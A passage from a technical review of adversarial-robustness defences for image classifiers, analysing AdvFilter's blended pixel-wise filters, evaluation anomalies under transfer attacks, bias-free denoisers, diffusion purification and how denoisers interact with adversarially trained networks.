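where q runs over the neighbourhood and c over the three colour channels. Huang and colleagues call the result an uncertainty map, although it isn't a probability. It is closer to a measure of how little the filter smooths. A kernel that leaves the pixel unchanged has a largest weight of 1, and a 3 × 3 box filter has a largest weight of 1/9. For attacks of different strengths on the same photograph, the maps look visibly different.

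A small network with six convolutional layers receives the two maps and outputs a weight W between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The final image is

$$\hat I_p = W_p\, \hat I^{\text{all}}_p + (1 - W_p)\, \hat I^{\text{strong}}_p$$

If the all-strengths decoder gives a pixel the value 107, the strong-attack decoder gives it 102 and W is 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 107 + 0.6 × 102 = 104.

Both filtered images are weighted sums of the same attacked pixels, so the blend is one too:

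$$\hat I_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} \Big( W_p\, w^{\text{all}}_{p,q} + (1 - W_p)\, w^{\text{strong}}_{p,q} \Big)\, I^*_q$$

AdvFilter therefore remains a pixel-wise filter with kernels of the original size. The second decoder and the maps only change how it computes each kernel.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and both decoders with the image-level loss, updating each decoder only on attacks at its own strengths. They then freeze these parts and train the small blending network on all twelve strengths. The aim of this second stage is correct classification, so it uses a semantic-level loss, a cross-entropy between ResNet50's outputs for the cleaned and original images.

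### What the blend gains and loses

| ε | Plain filter | All-strengths decoder | Strong-attack decoder | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92.8% | 93.4% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.0001 | 89.9% | 90.3% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 0.0003 | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.0005 | 74.7% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| 0.001 | 48.4% | 53.2% | 81.7% | 76.8% |
| 0.003 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.005 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 50.5% | 11.8% |
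| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 28.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.03 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.05 | 7.6% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 27.8% | 27.7% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

The blend beats the plain filter at ten of the thirteen strengths, by up to 28 percentage points, and loses only half a point of clean accuracy. At three of the weakest strengths it also beats both of its decoders, so mixing the two images can be better than using either one alone.

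In the middle of the range, however, the blend scores much lower than the strong-attack decoder alone. At 0.003, the blend scores 29.5% and the decoder 65.8%. At 0.005, the scores are 11.8% and 50.5%.

A likely reason is that averaging the two images restores part of the perturbation. Suppose the all-strengths decoder leaves a perturbation of 0.003 almost intact and the other decoder removes it. If W is 1/3, the blend still contains a perturbation of about 0.001, which was enough to make the undefended ResNet50 misclassify most images. The blending network would have to set W close to zero, but it can base W only on the two largest kernel weights at each pixel. If the kernels for an attack at 0.003 are much like those for a clean image, the network can't determine which decoder should get more weight. Huang and colleagues' point about middle strengths resembling their neighbours may therefore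 explain the blend's failure better than the plain filter's.

The two decoders also give a rough idea of how much results vary between trained networks. The all-strengths decoder and the plain filter were trained on the same attacks, but they differ by about five points at 0.001 and six at 0.1. The strong-attack decoder differs more from the separate filter trained on strong perturbations. The decoder scores 87.5% on clean images and 28.5% at 0.01, while the filter scores 79.1% and 52.5%. Sharing an encoder with the other decoder might explain this difference, but head 4 shared even more of its network and matched the separate filter almost exactly.

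Averages over the strengths make the comparison shorter but depend on which strengths go into them:

| Defence | All 13 strengths | 0 to 0.001 (5 strengths) | 0.003 to 0.05 (5 strengths) | 0.1 to 0.5 (3 strengths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 34.5% | 77.7% | 3.4% | 14.1% |
| All-strengths decoder | 35.0% | 79.9% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| Strong-attack decoder | 48.9% | 85.5% | 34.7% | 11.6% |
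| Blend | 40.8% | 86.9% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Better decoder at each strength | 49.8% | 87.4% | 34.7% | 12.6% |
| Separate filter, strong perturbations | 48.2% | 78.0% | 46.4% | 1.6% |

On average over all thirteen, the blend scores about six points higher than the plain filter but eight points lower than the strong-attack decoder alone. Always picking the better decoder would add less than one point to the strong-attack decoder's average. The blend beats the strong-attack decoder mainly on clean images and on perturbations weaker than half a grey level, which rounding to whole grey levels would usually remove.

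The thirteen strengths are unevenly spaced, with five of them between 0 and 0.001, and a different summary changes the ranking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes comparing attacks by the area under the curve of accuracy against strength, and defences can be compared the same way. With straight lines between the points and ε running from 0 to 0.5, the average height of the curve is 15.5% for the plain filter, 15.4% for the strong-attack decoder and 14.2% for the blend. The plain filter moves from last place to first because nine-tenths of that range lies above 0.05, where its high accuracy at 0.3 raises its average. An average is useful only if its weights reflect the attacks the defender expects.

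### Accuracy that rises with the strength of the attack

The plain filter's accuracy falls to 0.4% at a strength of 0.01, then climbs to 27.8% at 0.3. A stronger attack should not be easier to resist. A limit of 0.3 permits every perturbation that a limit of 0.01 permits, so for the strongest possible attack on the defended system,

$$\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; A(\varepsilon_2) \le A(\varepsilon_1)$$

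where A is accuracy on the same images. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 could just submit the images already made at 0.01 and hold the system to 0.4%. The 27.8% therefore describes one particular set of attacked images and says nothing about how the system would fare against an attacker who may change pixels by 0.3.

Projected gradient descent reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. But the attack did not account for the filter, and its strongest perturbations survived filtering less well than weaker ones. The filter's training included attacks at 0.3, so it may have learned to recognise the pattern that this attack produces at that strength. An attacker who computed the perturbation through the filter could avoid the pattern.

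Replacing the accuracy at each strength with the lowest accuracy at that or any weaker strength corrects for this as far as the published figures allow. The averages over the thirteen strengths then become 30.5% for the plain filter, 38.2% for the blend, 47.5% for the strong-attack decoder and 48.2% for the separate filter trained on strong perturbations. Only the last average is unchanged, because that filter's accuracy never rises as the perturbation gets stronger. These figures still come from a transfer attack, so they are upper limits on accuracy under an adaptive attack.

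Evaluators look for such rises to check whether an attack works. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five checks from Athalye and colleagues. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit grows, and an attack without a limit should always succeed. Single-step attacks should not beat iterated ones, attacks without access to the model should not beat those with access, and random search should not find a harmful perturbation where the gradient attack found none. As expected, the accuracy of the paper's own defence falls from 44.8% at a strength of 8/255 to 26.6% at 16/255, 14.7% at 32/255 and 8.1% at 64/255.

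*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports an example of the opposite pattern. A classifier trained on single-step attacks at 16/255 was 71.0% accurate on clean images, 77.0% under a single-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. Its accuracy was 0% under projected gradient descent at 8/255. The rising accuracy reflects a weakness in the attack both here and with AdvFilter. This classifier's gradients misled the single-step attack, whereas the attack on AdvFilter never used the filter's gradients.

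Accuracy that falls as the perturbation gets stronger doesn't prove that the attack is sound. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose developers cited such a fall as evidence of robustness, although its accuracy was still nearly 40% at a strength of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the strength until accuracy reaches 0%. If it never does, the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly.

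*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes making the whole curve the main result of an evaluation, instead of accuracy at one strength. It estimates the curve with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. A curve estimated this way cannot rise, because an image that fails at one strength counts as a failure at every higher one. This removes the anomaly from the plot, but the attack still has to target the whole defended system.

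### Noise levels in ordinary denoising

Networks that remove random noise also depend on the noise levels they were trained on. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of denoiser on limited ranges of Gaussian noise. Each worked well within its training range and failed outside it.

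They traced the failure to the constants that each layer adds to its result, known as biases. Around any given noisy image y, a network with the usual activation functions computes

$$f(y) = A_y\, y + b_y$$

where the matrix A_y multiplies the pixels and b_y is the combined effect of the constants. Both depend on the image. Within the training range b_y was small, but beyond it b_y grew enormously and the output deteriorated.

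Without the constants, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α as well:

$$f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y)$$

Without biases, a denoising network's output scales with its input, which helps at unfamiliar noise levels. If a photograph has noise with a standard deviation of 90 grey levels, dividing it by nine gives a faint photograph with noise of 10, a familiar level. The network's output for the original is exactly nine times its output for the faint one. A bias-free network trained only on noise up to 10 still worked well at 90, while the same network with biases failed. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they showed that biases prevent generalisation but did not fully explain why removing them allows it.

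Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, reports similar behaviour in a newer design. The network was trained on noise up to about 64 grey levels, but at a noise level of 200 it still improved the image from 7.4 dB to 20.0 dB. Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison.

Another solution is to give the network the image's noise level, which greatly helped Mildenhall and colleagues' kernel predictor on very noisy images. This isn't always necessary, since Markou's network does at least as well without it as FFDNet, an older denoiser that receives the noise level. In BUIFD, a denoiser described in *WINNet* (2021), one network estimates the noise level, another supplies knowledge of what images usually look like, and a third combines this with the noisy image according to the estimate. AdvFilter's blend has a similar structure, but it has to infer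 the strength from kernel weights because it receives no explicit estimate.

A bias-free network acts as a pixel-wise filter, even if it wasn't designed as one, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Mohan and colleagues also found that the weights summed to one, avoided averaging across edges and spread over a wider area as the noise increased. A denoiser for adversarial images may likewise need to smooth more as attacks get stronger, and one that has learned to smooth too little will leave weak perturbations in place.

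The explanation for the failure of Mohan and colleagues' networks does not apply so easily to Huang and colleagues' filters. The networks failed outside their training range, but the plain filter failed at 0.005, a strength included in its training, so extreme values of b_y at unfamiliar strengths could not explain its failure. There is also no sign of such values in the results for the filter trained on strong perturbations, which did best on attacks much weaker than those it had trained on.

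Dividing an attacked photograph by ten also doesn't produce the image an attacker would make from a faint photograph. The perturbation depends on the classifier, which has its own bias terms, and the attacker recomputes it for each limit on its strength. Mohan and colleagues tested Gaussian and uniform noise, neither of which depends on a classifier. When they added blur, removing the denoiser's bias terms did not help with unfamiliar blur levels.

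Removing the biases from a kernel predictor would not make the filtered image scale in proportion to the input. Doubling the input would also double the predicted kernel weights, so the filtered image would be four times as bright. Dividing each kernel by the sum of its weights would fix this, provided the sum isn't zero. A bias-free additive denoiser avoids this problem because its predicted correction doubles along with the image.

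### Defences that adjust to each image

Recent work on adapting to perturbation strength mostly concerns diffusion models. In methods such as DiffPure, the main setting is how much random noise to add before cleaning. According to *NADD* (2026), adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also makes the model more likely to rebuild the image as something from another class.

In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose the amount of noise separately for each image. Their method, SSNI, uses a network that estimates the score, a vector pointing in the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. This vector tends to be short for clean images, and in their measurements on CIFAR-10 its length grew steadily as the attack strength rose from 0 to 8/255, so the length can serve as an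 estimate of attack strength.

SSNI averages the score over several small amounts of added noise and converts its length s(x) into a number of noise steps:

$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + e^{-(s(x)-\mu)/\tau}}$$

Here t* is the fixed number that the original method uses (100 for DiffPure), and μ is the average of s over 5,000 clean images. τ sets how sharply the amount changes with s, and b allows the amount to exceed t*. An image with a score of average length gets half of the maximum amount, and a strongly attacked image gets nearly all of it.

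Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three diffusion defences and attacked each whole system, including the step that chooses the noise. The CIFAR-10 results are for projected gradient descent at 8/255 with 200 steps, averaged over random draws:

| Defence | Clean, fixed noise | Clean, with SSNI | Attacked, fixed noise | Attacked, with SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.7% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
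| GDMP, which keeps the output close to the input | 92.5% | 94.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
| GNS, which adds noise in gradual steps | 90.1% | 93.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |

Clean accuracy rises by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Under attack, only GDMP improves by more than one point. The test used 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for accuracies near 50%, so the other two gains could easily be chance. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gains under attack are somewhat larger, at 1.0 to 4.8 points, but GDMP still reaches only 5.2%. Adapting to perturbation strength seems mainly to avoid unnecessary damage to clean images, as AdvFilter's blend also does.

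*Divide and Conquer* (2025) instead adds more noise to the pixels that the classifier relies on and less to the rest, on the grounds that treating every pixel alike damages normal pixels. Like AdvFilter's weight map, this method can treat parts of an image differently, but it does so according to the classifier's attention and doesn't estimate the attack's strength.

Any estimate of perturbation strength gives the attacker another target. If the estimator rates a perturbation as weak, the defence would filter it lightly, whatever its real size. Sun and colleagues' attacks included the estimator, so they could exploit this. Huang and colleagues computed their attacks on the classifier alone, although the largest kernel weight, the six convolutional layers and the blend all pass gradients back to the image. An adaptive attack could therefore push W towards whichever decoder leaves more of the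 perturbation in place.

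## The case that a denoiser adds to an adversarially trained network

A filter that leaves part of a perturbation in the image can still work if the classifier tolerates what remains. Adversarial training gives a classifier some tolerance, so several researchers have placed a pre-processor in front of an adversarially trained network. Huang and colleagues tested this with three adversarially trained networks and concluded that the two defences complement each other. Their denoisers helped a great deal against plainly visible perturbations but made almost no difference against weaker ones, except for an additive denoiser on SVHN.

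### Why the two defences might complement each other

According to Huang and colleagues, denoising moves an attacked image closer to the classifier's training data, while adversarial training exposes the network to more varied data so that it can handle a wider range of inputs. Because these effects differ, neither method obviously makes the other redundant.

Ho and Vasconcelos's geometric argument for cleaning starts from the hypothesis that natural images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that attacked images lie just outside it. People can mentally project such an image back onto the manifold, but ordinary classifiers can't, so a pre-processor does it instead. In this account, adversarial training widens the band around the manifold in which the classifier is correct.

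Suppose a classifier has learned to tolerate changes of up to ε_t per pixel value. It should then classify a cleaned image correctly whenever

$$\|g(I+\delta) - I\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_t$$

where g is the pre-processor. If ε_t is 4 grey levels and the attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108, the classifier alone may fail. A denoiser that brings the pixel back to 103 leaves an error of 3, which the adversarially trained classifier can tolerate but an ordinary one may not. The denoiser has little to offer when the attack is already within the classifier's tolerance, and it fails when too much of the perturbation remains. It should help most in between.

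Adding a denoiser is also practical, because an owner can download an adversarially trained classifier and add a fixed denoiser without repeating the compute-intensive training.

The runner-up in the NIPS 2017 competition similarly put random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained model, as its developers describe in Kurakin and colleagues' paper. The developers stressed that these steps need no further training and are compatible with other defences. Their entry scored well above the organisers' best baseline, which also had adversarial training, but the two may have differed in other ways.

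*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the purifier NRP and another competition entry, NIPS-r3, among the many attempts to get the benefits of both approaches. Naseer and colleagues describe this as NRP's aim, although their method trains the purifier, but not the classifier, on freshly generated attacks.

### An adversarially trained ResNet50

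For their first test, Huang and colleagues took a ResNet50 from the models released with *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020). That paper improves adversarial training by replacing the network's usual activation function, which has a kink, with smooth alternatives. Its ResNet50s were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, or about 0.016. Huang and colleagues don't say which version they used.

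The tests used three fixed denoisers in front of the adversarially trained network: an additive one, a plain filter and AdvFilter's blend of two decoders. The attack was again 40 steps of projected gradient descent, run on 1,000 photographs at each attack strength.

| ε | Adversarially trained ResNet50 | With additive denoiser | With filter | With blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
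| 0.001 | 62.8% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.01 | 62.5% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| 0.03 | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| 0.05 | 60.7% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| 0.1 | 55.8% | 57.1% | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.3 | 14.8% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 9.2% | 34.1% | 34.5% |

Up to an attack strength of 0.03, adding a denoiser changes accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. The network alone loses only 0.4 points over this range, so a denoiser has almost no lost accuracy to recover. The filter raises accuracy by 3.2 points at 0.1 and by 30.7 points at 0.3, where the attacker can change each value by up to 76 grey levels. The blend does no better than the plain filter at 0.3 and lowers clean accuracy by more than a point.

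The network's clean accuracy of 62.8% is surprisingly low. *Smooth Adversarial Training* reports ImageNet accuracies of 68.8% for a ResNet50 with the ordinary activation function and 69.7% for one with the best smooth function. The competition photographs are apparently easier than ImageNet's, since an ordinary ResNet50 scores 91.3% on them and about 77% on ImageNet. An adversarially trained ResNet50 should therefore have scored well above 69% on them. Perhaps the network received images scaled differently from those it was trained on. If so, the test doesn't show what a denoiser adds when the network works properly.

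Under weak attacks, an ordinary ResNet50 with a good filter can do better than an adversarially trained ResNet50. With the separate filter trained on strong perturbations, the ordinary network was still ahead at an attack strength of 0.005, by 63.4% to 62.6%. Huang and colleagues didn't combine that filter with adversarial training, so the comparison leaves out the best filter for weak attacks.

### Two networks with denoising built in

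The other two tests used classifiers that already clean their internal features. *Enhancing Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pyramid Decoder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020) presents the feature pyramid decoder (FPD), which adds denoising layers to the early blocks of a classifier. It uses the cleaned features to redraw the image, then passes the redrawn image through the blocks again to classify it. FPD is trained on images with random noise. Adversarial training is optional, although Huang and colleagues call FPD an adversarial training method. They used an adversarially trained ResNet50 version for SVHN.

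Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced feature denoising (FD) in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. For each position, its denoising blocks compute a weighted average of the features across the whole image, then add the result to the original features. The whole network is trained adversarially, with perturbations of up to 16/256, or about 0.063. Huang and colleagues used a ResNeXt101, a larger network related to ResNet50, and tested it on the NeurIPS-2017 photographs.

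They trained the denoisers with the image-level loss, on attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet50 for SVHN and an ordinary ResNeXt101 for the photographs.

| ε | FPD, SVHN | FPD with additive denoiser | FPD with filter | FD, photographs | FD with additive denoiser | FD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 88.1% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| 0.01 | 85.6% | 86.1% | 85.0% | 81.6% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
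| 0.03 | 79.5% | 83.4% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| 0.05 | 79.3% | 85.7% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 70.0% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 53.4% | 77.7% | 57.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 33.5% | 56.7% | 37.3% | 10.8% | 26.6% | 61.9% |

On SVHN the additive denoiser is much better than the filter. It adds 3.9 points at a strength of 0.03, which is close to the 8/255 commonly used in tests on small images. At 0.3 it adds 24.3 points, while the filter adds only 3.6. Huang and colleagues say that both kinds of denoiser help above 0.05, which understates the additive denoiser's benefit.

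The additive denoiser's success is surprising because, in the earlier comparison, an additive denoiser trained on SVHN with the same loss barely helped an ordinary ResNet50. At a strength of 0.3, that classifier scored 0.1% with or without the denoiser. If the two denoisers are the same or similar, this contrast is the best support in the three tests for the idea that the defences complement each other. The denoiser may reduce the perturbation too little to help an ordinary classifier, but enough to bring it within the tolerance of a robust one.

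Huang and colleagues don't explain why the filter does worse here. FPD's and FD's layers both take weighted averages, as the filter does, yet the filter beats the additive denoiser on FD at 0.3. This suggests that repeated averaging doesn't explain the result on FPD. The filter also doesn't seem to blur the digits too much, since it lowers FPD's clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

FD scores well without a denoiser until the perturbation is very strong. At 0.1 it scores 80.0%, and adding either denoiser lowers this by about a point. The filter helps FD only at 0.3, but it already helped at 0.1 with the ResNet50, which was trained on weaker perturbations. This too fits the idea that a denoiser helps once an attack exceeds what the network can tolerate by itself.

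FD's most dramatic result, the rise from 10.8% to 61.9%, means little because it was measured at a strength of 0.5, which is too high for a meaningful test. It shows only that the filter works on the images this attack produced.

### Whether these gains add up

The figures from the first test are enough to check whether the gains add up. In the table, the accuracies for denoisers alone come from the earlier tests with an ordinary ResNet50 and the image-level loss. The undefended classifier scores 0% at all three strengths, so the gains add up only if the combination scores at least the sum of the two separate accuracies.

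| Denoiser and ε | Denoiser alone | Adversarial training alone | Both | Needed for the gains to add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, 0.03 | 3.1% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| Filter, 0.1 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 66.6% |
| Filter, 0.3 | 27.8% | 14.8% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Additive, 0.03 | 0% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Additive, 0.1 | 0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Additive, 0.3 | 0.5% | 14.8% | 29.0% | 15.3% |

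With the filter at 0.03, the combination does slightly worse than adversarial training alone, so even the weaker claim fails. At 0.1 it beats the better of the two defences by 3.2 points but falls 7.6 points short of the sum. At 0.3 it exceeds the sum by 2.9 points.

That last margin is small. Treating the three accuracies as measurements on separate samples of 1,000 images gives it a standard error of

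$$\sqrt{\frac{0.455 \times 0.545 + 0.278 \times 0.722 + 0.148 \times 0.852}{1000}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. Because the samples share their images, this is only a rough guide. The combination clearly beats either defence alone at 0.3, but whether the gains fully add up is uncertain.

The result also depends on which filter Huang and colleagues placed before the network. They state that they used the image-level loss for the other two tests but don't name the loss for this one. If they used the semantic-level filter, which scored 16.1% alone at 0.3, the combination would exceed the sum by 14.6 points at that level. It would fall 0.2 points short of the sum at 0.1, and would still fall short at 0.03.

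The additive denoiser passes at 0.1 and 0.3, even though its combined accuracy is lower than the filter's. When a denoiser doesn't improve accuracy by itself, the combination only has to match adversarial training alone to pass, so passing doesn't show that a defence is better. For the same reason, the additive denoiser passes easily on SVHN at 0.3, where FPD alone scores 53.4% and the combination 77.7%.

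For FD, Huang and colleagues don't report how the filter performs alone in front of an ordinary ResNeXt101. At 0.3, the gains would add up if the filter alone scored no more than 26.7%. It scored 27.8% with an ordinary ResNet50, so the gains may or may not add up for FD.

### Which network the attacks targeted

All three tests used transfer attacks, computed on networks that had neither a denoiser nor adversarial training. Huang and colleagues state this for two of the tests. For FPD, they trained an ordinary ResNet50 on SVHN and attacked it. For FD, they attacked the standard ResNeXt101 supplied with the software library PyTorch.

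They don't name the target in the first test, but their results indicate that it was the ordinary ResNet50. The table of results begins with the accuracy after the attack and before any defence, and all thirteen values match those for that network in the earlier comparison of filtering and adding. The attacked images are therefore almost certainly the same.

The effect of additional attack steps supports the same conclusion. At a strength of 0.3, the adversarially trained network's accuracy rises from 13.2% under 10 steps to 17.8% under 90. If the attack targets that network, more steps should lower its accuracy, or at least not raise it. If the attack targets a different network, extra steps can fit the perturbation too closely to that network and make it less effective on others. Huang and colleagues instead interpret the results at different step counts as evidence that the defences perform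 stably.

Published results for attacks on the robust networks themselves are much lower:

| Network | Attack on the network itself | Huang and colleagues' transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 33.0% to 42.3% at 0.016 | 62.4% at 0.03 |
| FPD with adversarial training, ResNet50 | 35% at 0.031 | 79.5% at 0.03 |
| FD, ResNeXt101 | 56.0% (10 steps) or 40.4% (100 steps) at 0.063 | 81.4% at 0.05 and 80.0% at 0.1 |

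The comparison is rough for the ResNet50 and FD because the published figures come from ImageNet, while the others come from the easier competition photographs. But for FPD, Li and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on SVHN at the same strength. FPD's adversarially trained ResNet50 version scored 88% when the perturbations came from an ordinary ResNet50 and 35% when they came from the network itself.

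### What a test with an unaware attacker can support

In the three tests, the attacker has an ordinary classifier and doesn't know that the owner uses a denoiser or an adversarially trained network. Adding a denoiser then does little harm at any perturbation strength and helps when the perturbation is very strong. On SVHN, an additive denoiser also helps at a more realistic strength. These results could be reason enough to add a denoiser if the owner expects only reused perturbations.

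Even this conclusion depends on the choice of transfer attack. Huang and colleagues trained the denoisers on projected gradient descent against the same kind of ordinary network that they attacked in the tests, so the test perturbations were similar to those used in training. Weng and colleagues tried several attacks designed specifically to transfer between networks, at a strength of 16/255, computing the perturbations on an undefended Inception v3. A relatively simple one succeeded on 36.2% of images against HGD, 35.4% against NIPS-r3 and 24.9% against NRP. The strongest succeeded on 80.6%, 80.1% and 59.1%, respectively.

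Xie and colleagues found an even larger effect when they tested FD. They used the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, at strengths up to 32/256, and counted an image as correct only if the defence withstood all five. HGD's winning entry, which included two adversarially trained classifiers, scored 0.04%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising scored 43.1%. Both HGD's denoisers and the ResNet-152 had been trained on attacks of at most half this strength.

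Huang and colleagues could have made their tests more informative by attacking the adversarially trained classifier and then cleaning the resulting images. This would still be a transfer attack on the combined system, but it would leave lost accuracy for the denoiser to recover at realistic strengths. At 4/255, an attack on the ResNet50 itself reduces its accuracy from about 69% on clean images to between 33.0% and 42.3%. In their own tests, the network lost almost no accuracy up to 0.03, so the denoisers had almost none to recover there.

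Transfer tests can't show that the combination withstands an attacker who knows about the denoiser, but FD provides some evidence that denoising and adversarial training can work together under an adaptive attack. When Xie and colleagues computed the attack through the denoising blocks, adding four blocks to an adversarially trained ResNet-152 raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 attack steps, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000. Blocks with the same extra layer but no denoising operation helped less, so the gain isn't due to the larger network alone. FPD's results are mixed. Under attacks on the network itself, adding FPD to adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on SVHN from 26% to 35%, but lowered ResNet-101's accuracy on MNIST from 76% to 64%.

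These built-in layers are trained together with the classifier, whereas a fixed pre-processor does not adapt to the network behind it. Xie and colleagues also distinguish cleaning features from cleaning pixels, and note that attackers with full access have already circumvented pixel denoisers.

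## The case that a denoiser weakens an adversarially trained network

An attacker who knows about a denoiser can attack it along with the classifier. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for small perturbations, but the denoiser in front of it usually has no such training. When Zhou and colleagues attacked such combinations with full knowledge of both parts, the classifiers were much less accurate than they were without a denoiser. They call this the robustness degradation effect.

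### How a denoiser can enlarge a perturbation

An additive denoiser D turns a clean image I into I + D(I), and an attacked one into I + δ + D(I + δ). The two cleaned images differ by

$$\delta + \big[ D(I+\delta) - D(I) \big]$$

If the denoiser works, the bracket is close to −δ and the perturbation cancels. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the bracket has that size or sign. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108. The denoiser should output −8, but if the attacker has arranged the surrounding pixels so that it outputs +11, the classifier receives 119. The classifier was trained to tolerate changes of 8 grey levels, and this pixel has changed by 19.

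These numbers are invented, but Zhou and colleagues measured an increase of about that size. The average L1 distance from the original images, which is based on absolute pixel differences, rose from 7.51 for the attacked images to 18.68 after cleaning. They don't state the unit, but an average change in grey levels would fit, since the limit was 8 and projected gradient descent (PGD) changes most pixels by close to that amount.

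A denoiser can move attacked images further from the originals and still give some protection. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that a diffusion model did this on CIFAR-10, increasing the Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of that change came from the model's own random noise, which the attacker doesn't choose. When they held the noise fixed and varied only the input, a neighbourhood of images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. The harm therefore depends on how far the attacker can move the denoiser's output. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure this separately, but their denoisers barely changed clean accuracy, so the attacker's influence on the output probably caused the damage.

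The usual training doesn't fix this weakness, because its adversarial images are made by attacking the classifier alone and none of them target the denoiser. Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that their autoencoder and classifier together were easier to attack than the classifier alone.

### Three denoisers in front of robust classifiers

Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained several ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the others with three variants of it, TRADES, MMA and MART. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, MMA is designed to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, and MART puts extra weight on misclassified images.

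They trained three pre-processors with the TRADES classifier: APE-GAN and NRP, which generate a new image, and HGD, an additive denoiser. They then placed the same pre-processors in front of the other classifiers. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, computed through both the pre-processor and the classifier. The last two columns are for JATP, their proposed remedy.

| Classifier's training | Alone | With APE-GAN | With NRP | With HGD | With JATP | With JATP, joint version |
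|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 43.3% | 27.4% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| MMA | 43.6% | 29.0% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| MART | 48.5% | 34.3% | 21.3% | 11.0% | 46.8% | 48.3% |

All three older pre-processors seriously harm every classifier. HGD is the worst, removing about four-fifths of the robust accuracy. But on clean images, the first classifier scores 82.4% alone and 82.6% with HGD, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would not notice a problem.

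HGD's training may explain why it does worst. Liao and colleagues found that HGD adds its own perturbation that makes images easier to classify. A network that can push the classifier towards the right answer with small changes can probably also push it towards a wrong one if an attacker controls the network's input.

The denoisers also lower the TRADES classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 44.1% alone to 18.5% with NRP, 17.4% with HGD and 16.4% with APE-GAN. Some of these attacks were clearly imperfect, though. HGD scored higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD (17.4% against 13.8%), although AutoAttack should be the harder test. APE-GAN fell from 34.9% under PGD to 16.4% under AutoAttack, and from the best of the three denoisers to the worst.

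The ranking of the pre-processors is therefore unreliable. The finding that they weaken the network is more reliable, because the attack may have missed harmful perturbations, and a perfect attack could only lower the scores with a pre-processor further. It might also lower the classifier's own score, but two versions of PGD with different losses both give 43.3% for the first classifier, so that figure is unlikely to be far too high.

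### Training the pre-processor against attacks on the whole system

Zhou and colleagues retrained the denoisers APE-GAN and HGD on attacks computed through both the denoiser and the classifier, keeping the original losses. Accuracy improved considerably but remained below that of the classifier alone. They concluded that the loss also had to change, and developed joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP).

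In each training step, JATP first looks for the perturbation that most distorts the features inside the combined system:

$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here f is the output of an internal layer, and d measures the difference between two sets of features. The attack uses features instead of labels to avoid label leaking.

JATP then updates the pre-processor g with a loss that has three parts. The first is a cross-entropy with an additional term. If p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for the cleaned attacked image, and y is the correct class, it is

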